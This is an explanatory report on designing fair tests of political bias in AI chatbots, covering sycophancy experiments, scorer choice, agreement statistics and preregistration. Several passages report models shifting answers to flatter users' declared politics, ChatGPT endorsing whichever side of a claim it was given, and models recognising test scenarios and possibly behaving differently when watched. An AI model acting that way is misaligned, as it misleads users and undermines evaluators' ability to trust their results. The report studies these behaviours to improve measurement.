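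The main questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, so Törnberg and Schimmel knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered them. They compared each model's answers with those of each party using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. For example, a model might pick the first of four options ranging from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", while 60% of Democrats picked the first and 40% the second. To match the model, 40% of the Democrats' answers would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.4 steps, or 0.13 after dividing by the maximum of three.

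They then counted the questions on which each model was closer to the Democrats. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the six models gave these results:

| Information about the asker | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the first row for each model |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
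| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

A conservative asker reduced the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. A progressive asker raised the share by 10 to 17 points. Measured by distance, the average shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that standard bias tests partly measure how models adapt to the tester. On their reading, models answer multiple-choice political questions as if an academic were asking and wanted a left-leaning answer. A user's claim to be progressive then changes the answers little, while a claim to be conservative changes them more because it signals that the user wants a different answer. If they are right, skeptics can attribute a good part of the measured lean to models adapting to a presumed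 academic.

### Could a ceiling explain the difference?

The asymmetry has a simpler possible explanation. A model that already agrees with Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left and a lot of room to move right. It could lean left by default, be equally sycophantic toward both kinds of user, and still produce this asymmetry.

A rough calculation supports this. At the middle of each range in the table, the share of Democratic-leaning answers starts at 73.5%, rises to 89% for a progressive asker and falls to 28.5% for a conservative one. The rise is 15.5 points out of a possible 26.5, or 58%, and the fall is 45 points out of a possible 73.5, or 61%, so the two shifts are nearly equal relative to the room available. Odds are another reasonable scale, and they leave some asymmetry, though much less than eight to one. The odds of a Democratic-leaning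 answer rose about threefold for the progressive and fell about sevenfold for the conservative.

In the example above, no single answer could get closer to the Democrats than 0.13, because the Democrats disagree among themselves. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' average distance from the Democrats was 0.26 with no information about the asker, 0.19 with a progressive asker and 0.72 with a conservative one. GPT-5 started at 0.17 and got no closer for a progressive, which suggests that it was already about as close as it could get. The factor of eight is also unreliable because it comes from dividing by the shift to the left, which is tiny. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the experiment and averaged four runs, that shift disappeared.

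Törnberg and Schimmel consider a ceiling effect, noting that the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right for a conservative user, as a ceiling would produce. The paper uses this to reject the idea that models resist conservative users. But a ceiling also weakens the paper's own case, because the asymmetry then cannot show which kind of user the models assumed at the start.

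More direct evidence comes from asking the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. Given no information about the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. When the models described the likely asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. However, the models placed this person's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. A model that treats the left-leaning answer as correct might also predict that a neutral researcher wants to hear it.

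Three other apparent users provide the best evidence against the idea that the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined professor. Törnberg and Schimmel tried "an ordinary American answering a survey", a retiree with a survey from the mail and a student doing homework for a civics class. If the idea were right, the retiree should have received clearly more conservative answers. The retiree and the ordinary American moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative Republican did, and the student hardly moved them.

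So an accuser can still say that these models leaned left for an asker with no obvious politics, while a skeptic can say that the lean was not a fixed ideology, since one sentence reversed it. The camps could test the ceiling explanation by choosing questions on which a model starts halfway between the parties and has equal room to move either way.

Chalkidis's results suggest what an adversarial collaboration might find. GPT 5.4 mini was close to neutral when neutral users asked it about immigration. When users' questions and requests for opinions implied that they favored more immigration, its answers moved 0.78 to 1.62 points to the left, toward the users' view. When users implied that they favored less immigration, its answers stayed near the middle.

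### Declared politics and real users

The two experiments conveyed the user's politics differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Törnberg and Schimmel's users named their party and ideology, while Chalkidis's revealed their opinions through the way they asked. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas and found that identity and opinion are separate triggers. A model that shifts a lot for a stated opinion may shift little for an identity, and vice versa. When a user gave both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. A joint study should therefore vary identity and opinion separately.

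Few people announce their ideology before asking a question, and the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" may work partly as a request for a conservative answer. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, avoided both problems by using real users' accounts. A browser extension sent the questions and recorded the replies. The researchers never told ChatGPT anything about the users' politics, so it could draw only on what it remembered from earlier conversations.

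The researchers had two answers for each memory setting, so they could subtract the ordinary variation between answers from the difference between settings. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, mostly toward the user's own party. Occasionally it was large. With memory off, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that the judges scored as neutral. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and received the most pro-Democratic score possible.

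The average effect was tiny compared with the swings that Törnberg and Schimmel produced. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but stating the user's party outright probably produces a much larger effect than ordinary use does. The Princeton figures are preliminary and may be too low. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location, so the Princeton comparison misses any slant that comes from those.

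The cheapest design for a joint study would be to run most questions with no information about the asker, then repeat a random sample with users who say they are Democrats, users who say they are Republicans, and users who reveal their opinions without naming a party. Volunteers from both parties could then send a smaller set of questions from their own accounts. If the answers shifted a lot for users who declared a party but not for the volunteers, both camps would know that those shifts have little bearing on daily use.

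### Models that recognize a test

A model may also detect that the user isn't real. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included remarks about being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic took this as an "urgent sign" that it needed more realistic scenarios. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can distinguish test transcripts from real conversations well above chance.

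Language models can probably spot political tests easily. Chalkidis had three models rank the same kinds of prompts that people had ranked, and the models separated the templated prompts from the most convincing ones about twice as sharply as the people did. Most of the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study inferred from the multiple-choice format alone that a pollster or researcher was asking.

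It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, telling models that an academic was auditing them also made little difference, though many of the models may have already assumed this. But a reminder to be fair can sometimes remove a bias. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents graded answers labeled as coming from different language models, and the labels influenced the grades. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. An accuser can reasonably worry that signs of a bias test have the same effect as such an instruction, making a company's model answer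 more fairly than it usually would.

Testers cannot reliably tell how often a model recognizes a test by counting how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behavior, found such mentions in 43% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.5 and in 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or might just show it less.

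To measure this effect, the camps could write a subset of questions in two forms with the same political content, one that looks like a survey and one that looks like a message from an ordinary user. If the answers to the two forms differ by more than the smallest difference that matters to the camps, they should rely on the realistic form. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that when a model responds to signs of a test, researchers should narrow their claims to match. The camps would then say that the model was even-handed on survey-style questions, without claiming the same for daily use. Answers from volunteers' own accounts are a further check, because those accounts include a real person's history.

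### Letting each camp choose its ground

A joint team could spend months arguing about whether a 30-word limit is fair. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2024) suggest a way around such arguments in *Assume a can opener*, a response to *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*. In that earlier paper, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues proposed integrative experiment design, in which researchers first map the many ways experiments on a topic could differ, then run experiments across the whole map instead of testing one idea at a time.

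Clark and colleagues liked the idea but doubted that like-minded researchers would draw the map honestly, because researchers often know of conditions in which their theory might fail and avoid them. Clark and colleagues would instead have rival camps draw the map together, with each camp identifying the areas where its own theory should predict best. Both camps may turn out to be right, under different conditions. One participant in an adversarial collaboration told Isch and colleagues that the work had shown "when my collaborator's intuition holds" and when their own did.

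Applied to a test of AI bias, this could work as follows:

1. **Each camp nominates questions.** They might choose 100 each, with evidence that people really ask such things, such as forum posts, chat logs or a company's summaries of user requests. They keep the questions secret from the companies until the run.
2. **Each camp nominates conditions.** These are the instructions, answer lengths and kinds of asker under which it expects to be right, again with evidence of real use.
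3. **Both camps predict every result.** They give a number for each condition, including those their opponents chose.
4. **The arbiter runs everything.** Every question goes through every condition several times, so that the camps can separate real differences from ordinary variation.
5. **The paper reports each condition separately.** It also gives one overall figure, with weights that the camps have agreed on beforehand.

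For the dispute over the Post's test, the nominations might have looked like this:

| Condition | Nominated by | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of at most 30 words | Accusers | The model usually leaves out the right-leaning argument |
| The user asks which policy the model would choose | Accusers | The model usually chooses the left-leaning one |
| The chat app with its normal settings | Skeptics | The model presents both sides in nearly every answer |
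| The user has mentioned voting Republican | Skeptics | The lean shrinks or reverses |

With 200 questions, these four conditions, five repetitions and two models, the arbiter would collect 8,000 answers, about a quarter of what Törnberg and Schimmel collected. If there were too many conditions to test every combination, the arbiter could test a spread of combinations, as Debevc and colleagues did with their 300.

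Clark and colleagues would also let the camps remove conditions that some of them consider fatally flawed. This makes sense when every extra condition requires hundreds of human participants, but an extra condition for an AI model costs comparatively little. A similar veto also eliminated 43 of 44 measures in the study of political rigidity by Bowes and colleagues. It would be better to allow a removal only if both camps agree. A camp that dislikes a condition could put its objection in writing before the run, and the paper would include it next to the result.

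The requirement of real use would exclude some conditions that a camp might otherwise veto. An accuser who wants the 30-word limit would have to show that people ask for very short answers to political questions, and a skeptic who wants long answers would have to show that people ask for those. If companies disclosed how common each kind of request is, the camps could weight the conditions by those frequencies. Without such data, they could give each camp's nominations half the weight in the overall figure, which would at least keep either side from winning just by nominating more conditions.

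## Deciding who scores the answers

Under the plan above, the arbiter would collect 8,000 answers, and someone would then have to decide which are slanted. The Washington Post used a reporter for this, and its critic used language models. Other testers have used thousands of ordinary readers or panels of experts. The choice matters because different scorers rate the same text differently. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist, wrote in Free Systems that models' grades for political bias often differ from the bias Americans perceive in the same answers.

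### Ordinary readers from both parties

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 political questions, which the Post later used, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 judgments of the answers, or about 18 per person and about 250 for each combination of model and topic.

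The readers compared two models' answers to the same question side by side, without the models' names, and judged their partisan slant. People have different ideas of what counts as "slightly slanted", but this matters less when the same person reads both answers. However, an answer's score may depend on the answer it appears next to. If most models lean left, a mildly left-leaning answer could look neutral beside the others.

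*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a larger left slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. Readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's, and the least in Google's. The slant they saw in OpenAI's models was four times as large as in Google's. When Hall and his colleagues repeated the study in late summer 2025, readers saw Grok as the most left-leaning of the five major models, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of them.

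The Democrats' verdict is the accusers' best evidence, because Democrats have no obvious reason to complain that a model favors them. A Republican who calls ChatGPT left-wing may just be repeating what he has heard.

Skeptics can reply that readers may see slant in accurate facts. Hall accepts this, and told Harrison that a model might seem biased merely because it adopts the tone of "I'll just tell you facts". He and his colleagues tried to limit the problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values. On the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because it "promotes fairness", and left out victims' families and deterrence. Readers called that answer left-leaning, and their judgment is hard to dismiss as hostility to facts because the answer omitted one side of the argument. But we can't infer from the results how readers would score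 a plain answer about climate change or tariffs.

A newer study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead asked 7,434 Americans, among other things, whether they approved of an answer and whether it was fair. Each person read four answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers grouped readers by their position on the issue rather than by party. On average, the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick got more approval from the liberal side, and only Grok 4.1's did not.

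The study also suggests that readers on opposite sides can agree on what makes a good answer. When the researchers told GPT to write one short paragraph for each side, approval differed between the sides by less than 5% on average. Readers' approval of these answers was less than 10% below their approval of answers that argued their own side.

Each answer in that study had only about 19 readers, counting both sides. That is enough to compare models across hundreds of answers, but not to judge a particular answer with much confidence. Adding readers would cost more, and Hall already considers surveys of this size too expensive to run regularly.

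### Language models as judges

Companies mostly use LLM judges, which can score thousands of answers in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from different political positions. The immigration questions range from one that calls border enforcement "racist" to one that says the country is being invaded. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 being very biased. It checked whether the answer expressed personal opinions, gave one-sided coverage, refused without justification, dismissed the user's viewpoint or amplified the user's slant.

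The highest scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers that OpenAI had prepared as examples of objectivity also scored above zero, so a score slightly above zero does not by itself show bias. OpenAI also reported that strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did, which accusers can cite as evidence.

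In Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, the blogger Peter Greene objected that loaded wording changes the question, so nobody should expect similar answers to the two extremes. OpenAI partly anticipated this by allowing a model to mirror the user's tone as long as its facts and coverage stay neutral. It is unclear whether the judge can separate tone from coverage, and OpenAI's post gives no results from a second judge or from human readers.

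The company's best-known figure, that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of bias, comes from applying the same judge to real traffic. That percentage is of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were political, a tenth of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, uses a different test. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one for an essay arguing for the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay arguing for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count against the model. The judge also recorded how often models mentioned opposing views and how often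 they refused.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt that tells them to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. It used other companies' prompts where they were public, and acknowledged that such prompts can noticeably change the results. OpenAI could therefore argue that the gap between 89% and 95% comes more from the setup than from the models.

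Scores on this test have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, against 94.9% for its predecessor. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Much of the improvement came from humorous stories that argue a political position. A Claude model again judged the answers. With so few failures left, the test now reveals little about which of the best models is more even-handed, and the camps would need harder pairs.

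### Changing the judge

Anthropic checked whether its choice of judge mattered. When GPT-5 scored a sample of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

The models' overall scores changed more than these percentages suggest. Across the tested models, Sonnet's scores correlated at more than 0.99 with Opus's but at 0.86 with GPT-5's, where 1 would mean that two judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly. The largest gap was for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagree. Claude failed such pairs because that answer had not done what the user asked. Part of the difference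 may also come from the different ways the two judges reported their scores.

Whether a polite non-answer passes depends on how "even-handed" is read, and both readings are defensible. A joint team would have to choose one before the run and should include it in the judge's written instructions.

The more familiar objection is that companies are grading themselves. Hall argues in Free Systems that a model with a political bias may be unable to detect that bias in text like its own, and that the public will not trust a grade from the company whose product is being graded. Some evidence from outside politics supports the first argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A judge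 that leaves out the same conservative argument as the model it is scoring would probably not detect the omission.

Anthropic's judge placed Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models, so the results do not look like crude favoritism. They could still reflect shared blind spots.

Some academics have used judges from companies whose models they were not testing. In *Poli-Bias*, Claude scored only other companies' models, and a second judge from a different developer scored the same answers. Chalkidis used three judges, from China, the European Union and the United States. Their scores were close overall but furthest apart on the war between Russia and Ukraine, and those from DeepSeek, the Chinese judge, differed most from the others.

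How well LLM judges agree with people depends a lot on the material. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, a November 2026 paper, reports encouraging figures.

 

The television study compared models' ratings of 250 news segments with those of human coders. Grok, GPT and Gemini models have different reputations, but the ratings of each accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the human scores. Chatbots' answers seem to be harder to score. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, a panel of LLM judges and three human volunteers rated the lean of 100 answers. The correlation between the panel's ratings and the volunteers' was 0.626, so one accounted for about 39% of the variation in the other, though the researchers had picked the kind of answer on which their judges agreed least. Cable news also tends to be more openly partisan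 than a chatbot, which probably makes it easier to rate.

### Expert panels

Forum AI, the evaluation company that Hall advises, thinks ordinary readers are the wrong people to score answers to hard questions. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the typical rater cannot tell whether an answer on Iranian nuclear negotiations, for example, gives the best version of each side's case. The company uses bipartisan experts, including former Cabinet officials, economists and journalists. They work under their own names, and the company expects their reputations to keep them honest.

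The experts do not read most of the answers. Forum AI says its staff interview them about how they would assess an answer, turn their responses into written criteria, and have them apply the criteria to real answers until their judgments are consistent. The company then adjusts LLM judges to reproduce the experts' verdicts and reasoning.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 responses from four chatbots to 3,136 prompts. Almost a quarter of the responses failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. In one pair of prompts, the first claimed that voter ID laws protect democracy and the second that they threaten it. ChatGPT endorsed whichever claim it received, and Grok took the conservative position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with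 both claims without taking a side.

Forum AI calls these responses "expert-judged", but the LLM judges scored them. The only evidence that these judges can stand in for the experts is their 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. The announcement refers readers to a white paper for the full method. It does not report how often the experts agreed with one another, whether the Republicans among them agreed with the Democrats, or whether the 86% holds for neutrality as well as for factual accuracy. A skeptic or an accuser would want all three numbers before accepting the 16-to-1 ratio.

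The company also argues that independent thinking matters more than having equal numbers of experts from each party. This may be true of the experts it has chosen, but the losing side in a joint study would certainly count how many came from each party. Experts seem most useful on questions with an agreed factual answer, where knowledge matters more than party. They are less useful for judging perceived slant, since a former Cabinet secretary has no special insight into what a voter in Ohio will find unfair.

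### Why agreement between scorers can mislead

An agreement of 92% or 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because two scorers who hardly read the answers can often agree by luck. If each independently calls 90% of answers balanced at random and the rest slanted, they will both say "balanced" 81% of the time and "slanted" 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the largest amount above chance that was possible:

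> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The six models in Anthropic's test scored about 90% on average. If both judges passed pairs at that rate, their 92% agreement would give a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, which is decent but much less impressive than 92% sounds. The same caution applies to Forum AI. If about a quarter of answers fail for neutrality, a judge that passed everything would be right about 75% of the time.

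Other judges did better in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 93.9% of labels, with a kappa of 0.885. They agreed least on climate change, mostly because they differed on whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position. Accusers and skeptics also disagree on this question, which can't be settled with statistics.

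Even a very high kappa shows only that the judges agree, and they could all be wrong in the same way. For *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) chose three judges that they had found to differ politically: a Grok model on the right, a GPT model on the left and a Claude model in between. Kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. The researchers also had the judges score three test answers from −100 (fully right-wing) to +100 (fully left-wing). A left-leaning answer averaged +50.1 and a right-leaning one −62.3, but an answer meant to be balanced scored +15.5, with little difference between the judges.

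The judges may share a bias, or the "balanced" answer may have leaned left a little. We can't determine which from their agreement. This matters a lot to the result, because the GPT model under test scored +29.1, and about half of that lean disappears if the balanced answer marks the true center. A joint study should include a few dozen such control answers, with both camps agreeing that each is left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced before any judge sees it.

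Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five small open models, choose the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206. The researchers calculated how many fully independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

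> 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

The best models did worse on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same calculation, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

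These tests did not cover politics, and models' political errors may overlap more or less than their other errors. Still, a panel with one judge each from the rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is less independent than it looks. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three best models voting alone were still slightly more accurate than the mixed group.

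### Counting each party's verdict separately

Human raters from two parties often disagree about which answers are slanted. Suppose Democratic and Republican raters read the same 100 answers. The Democrats flag 30 as slanted and the Republicans flag 60. Both groups flag 25 of the same answers.

| | Republicans flag it | Republicans do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Democrats flag it** | 25 | 5 | 30 |
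| **Democrats do not** | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two groups agree on 60 answers: both flag 25 of them, and neither flags the other 35. They would agree on 46 by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.26.

Averaging 30 and 60 gives 45, which isn't the number either party flagged and doesn't show how much they agree. Both parties might have flagged the same 45 answers, in which case they agree that the model has a problem. The average would also be 45 if each party flagged 45 answers that the other considered fine, so that they disagreed about every flagged answer. An average over all raters also depends on the sample. With twice as many Democrats as Republicans, it would fall from 45 to 40 even if nobody changed their mind.

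It is better to report two figures, an agreed minimum of 25 answers that both parties flag and a total of 65 (25 + 5 + 35) that at least one party flags. Skeptics would have to concede the 25, since their own side's voters see the slant too, and accusers could not present the 65 as common ground. In the two situations with an average of 45, the figures would be 45 and 45 in one and 0 and 90 in the other, so readers could tell them apart.

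The rule should count an answer as "flagged by anyone" only if most raters in at least one party flagged it, because with enough raters somebody will object to almost everything. Raters also have to say which side an answer favors. If Democrats think an answer favors Republicans and Republicans think it favors Democrats, both have flagged it, but they disagree about which side it favors. Such answers should count toward the total but not toward the agreed minimum.

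The 40 answers that only one party flagged deserve a closer look. If most of the 35 that only Republicans flagged state an expert consensus, the dispute is about facts, and the camps can check the answers for accuracy. If most are about abortion or guns, Republicans may have noticed that the answers left out arguments whose absence Democrats overlooked.

Reporting both figures is a less demanding standard than Stray's definition of neutrality, which requires the parties to be equally satisfied. Stray compares his definition to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

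### Hiding which model wrote the answer

Raters who know that Grok wrote an answer may let their opinion of Elon Musk affect their scores. Both of the large reader studies therefore hid the models' names. Studies that use language models as raters should hide the names too, since such labels also swayed the coding agents that Betley and colleagues tested.

Removing the model's name is not always enough. The arbiter should also delete phrases in which a model mentions its maker, make the formatting uniform, and replace links with neutral descriptions, because frequent links to X would suggest Grok. Raters should not know which camp nominated the question, what instructions the model received or how anyone else scored the answer. For paired prompts, the arbiter can sometimes hide the political side as well. *Poli-Bias* had its judges rescore some answers with the countries' names masked, and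 the scores hardly changed, which suggests the names had little influence on those judges. Masking the parties would be harder in an essay about abortion, where the argument itself reveals the side.

Some raters will still recognize a model's style. Once scoring is finished, the arbiter can ask all the raters to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess much better than chance, the paper should report that, along with whether the raters who guessed well scored the answers differently from the rest.

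### Combining people and models

The most practical way to score the 8,000 answers is to have people set the standard and models apply it. The arbiter would draw 400 answers at random, with equal numbers from each model and condition, and show each one to 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans. That makes 16,000 readings. If each person read 18 answers, as in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, the arbiter would need just under 900 people.

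An LLM judge from a company outside the study could then score all 8,000 answers, but only after the arbiter had compared it with each party's readers separately. A judge can match the average reader well and still agree much more with Democrats than with Republicans. One solution is to have it predict separately whether most Democrats would flag an answer and whether most Republicans would. The arbiter could use half of the 400 answers to adjust the judge's instructions and the other half to test it. If it passed, the study could report the agreed minimum and the total for every condition.

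The AI judge might not match human readers closely enough. Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. The camps should decide beforehand how closely the judge's scores must match those of each party's readers. If the judge falls short for either party, the headline result should come from the 400 answers that people read, even though it will be less precise.

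## Fixing the plan before anyone sees results

The camps have now settled the questions, the conditions, their predictions and the scoring. Someone could still quietly revise any of these once the answers come in. To prevent this, the camps can preregister the plan or submit it to a journal as a registered report.

### What a journal adds to a public plan

To preregister a study, researchers upload their plan to a site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which records the date. Nobody has to review the plan. The researchers then run the study, write it up and submit it to a journal, which can still reject it because of its results.

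A registered report goes to the journal before the study begins. At Stage 1, reviewers read the research question, the methods and the planned analysis, and can demand changes while they are still easy to make. If the reviewers and the editor are satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the paper whatever the results show, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. At Stage 2, the researchers add their results, and reviewers check whether they kept to the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can make only minor changes between the two stages, with the editor's approval, though they can add exploratory analyses at the end. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

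Reviewers who have already read the plan can also spot departures from it more easily, as *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out. With ordinary preregistration, a reader has to look up the plan and compare it with the finished paper.

In-principle acceptance would back up the camps' own agreement to publish. An accuser who thinks academics lean left may not trust a journal's reviewers, so the camps could ask the editor to invite one reviewer from each side's list. Even with this review, the camps should still design the study together, since Isch and colleagues argue that reforms such as preregistration cannot fix deeper conceptual problems.

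### The evidence from psychology

Registered reports support their researchers' hypotheses far less often than ordinary papers do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

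Registration may not explain the whole 52-percentage-point difference in how often the two formats supported their hypotheses, because nobody assigned researchers to a format at random. Someone who doubts a famous effect has a good reason to choose a registered report, because the journal will publish a failure to find it. The registered reports may therefore have tested hypotheses that were less likely to be true. The ordinary papers came from a search for the phrase "test the hypothesis", and partial support counted as support.

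Preregistration alone has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, and left out registered reports. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results in preregistered work, but their samples included registered reports.

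One explanation is that the journal's early promise to publish matters more than the public plan, because it gives researchers less reason to hope for a particular result. But the 44% and the 69% are not directly comparable, because Scheel and her colleagues counted one hypothesis per paper and van den Akker and colleagues counted them all. Researchers also chose for themselves whether to preregister.

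Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered studies were better prepared. Researchers had calculated the necessary sample size in 55% of the preregistered studies, compared with 23% of the others. The median sample size was also larger in the preregistered studies, at 216 compared with 116.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, using 19 criteria. They judged the registered reports much more rigorous and about equally original. In half the comparisons, the two papers shared a lead author or a journal, which makes it less likely that better researchers or better journals explain the whole difference.

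It is less clear whether registration makes readers trust a result. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, itself a registered report, tested this. The pilot clearly supported the researchers' prediction, but the main study was uninformative. A joint study should therefore not count on registration to win the public's trust. The main use of registration is to stop the camps from accusing each other of changing the rules.

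### How often researchers depart from their plans

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked whether the first preregistered studies to earn a badge from the journal *Psychological Science* had followed their plans. They had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not tell which version was final or because basic details were missing. Of the other 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The remaining 24 each had at least one departure that the study's own paper did not fully disclose.

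Some of the undisclosed changes were trivial, since even a typing error in the plan could count. But the most common ones concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies), and either can change a result.

Later work suggests that the problem persisted. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed departures from the plans, again often in exclusions and statistical models. More detailed templates generally led to better plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) compared 459 plans with the published articles and found that 52% of the studies left out hypotheses that the researchers had registered.

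Exclusion rules are especially important in AI tests because models refuse questions, and the handling of refusals strongly affected Convovo's result. A good plan states the rule in one sentence. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered language-model studies, and the plan for the fourth kept every question in the total even if the software could not interpret the model's answer.

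A departure from the plan can also improve a study. After registration, *Preregistration in practice* removed predictions of no effect from one of its comparisons because they made it unfair. It explained the change and also reported the original calculation, which gave almost the same answer. A joint study could make it a rule that the arbiter keeps a dated list of departures with each camp's view of them, and that the paper always includes the result of the original plan.

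### Why AI models need extra precautions

Preregistration works because researchers commit to a plan before the data exist. With human volunteers, this is usually easy to arrange. But an accuser could ask ChatGPT hundreds of political questions, keep the wording that produces the most slanted answers, and register it as a plan the next day. A skeptic could do the same with the most balanced answers. In either case, the date on the plan would be genuine, but it would not show that the plan was written before anyone saw results.

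Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that AI experiments need preregistration because they are so cheap. The expense of human experiments limits how many versions a researcher can try, but with AI only a prior commitment can set that limit. Vaccaro quotes economists who concluded instead that the low cost makes preregistration pointless for AI. If an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

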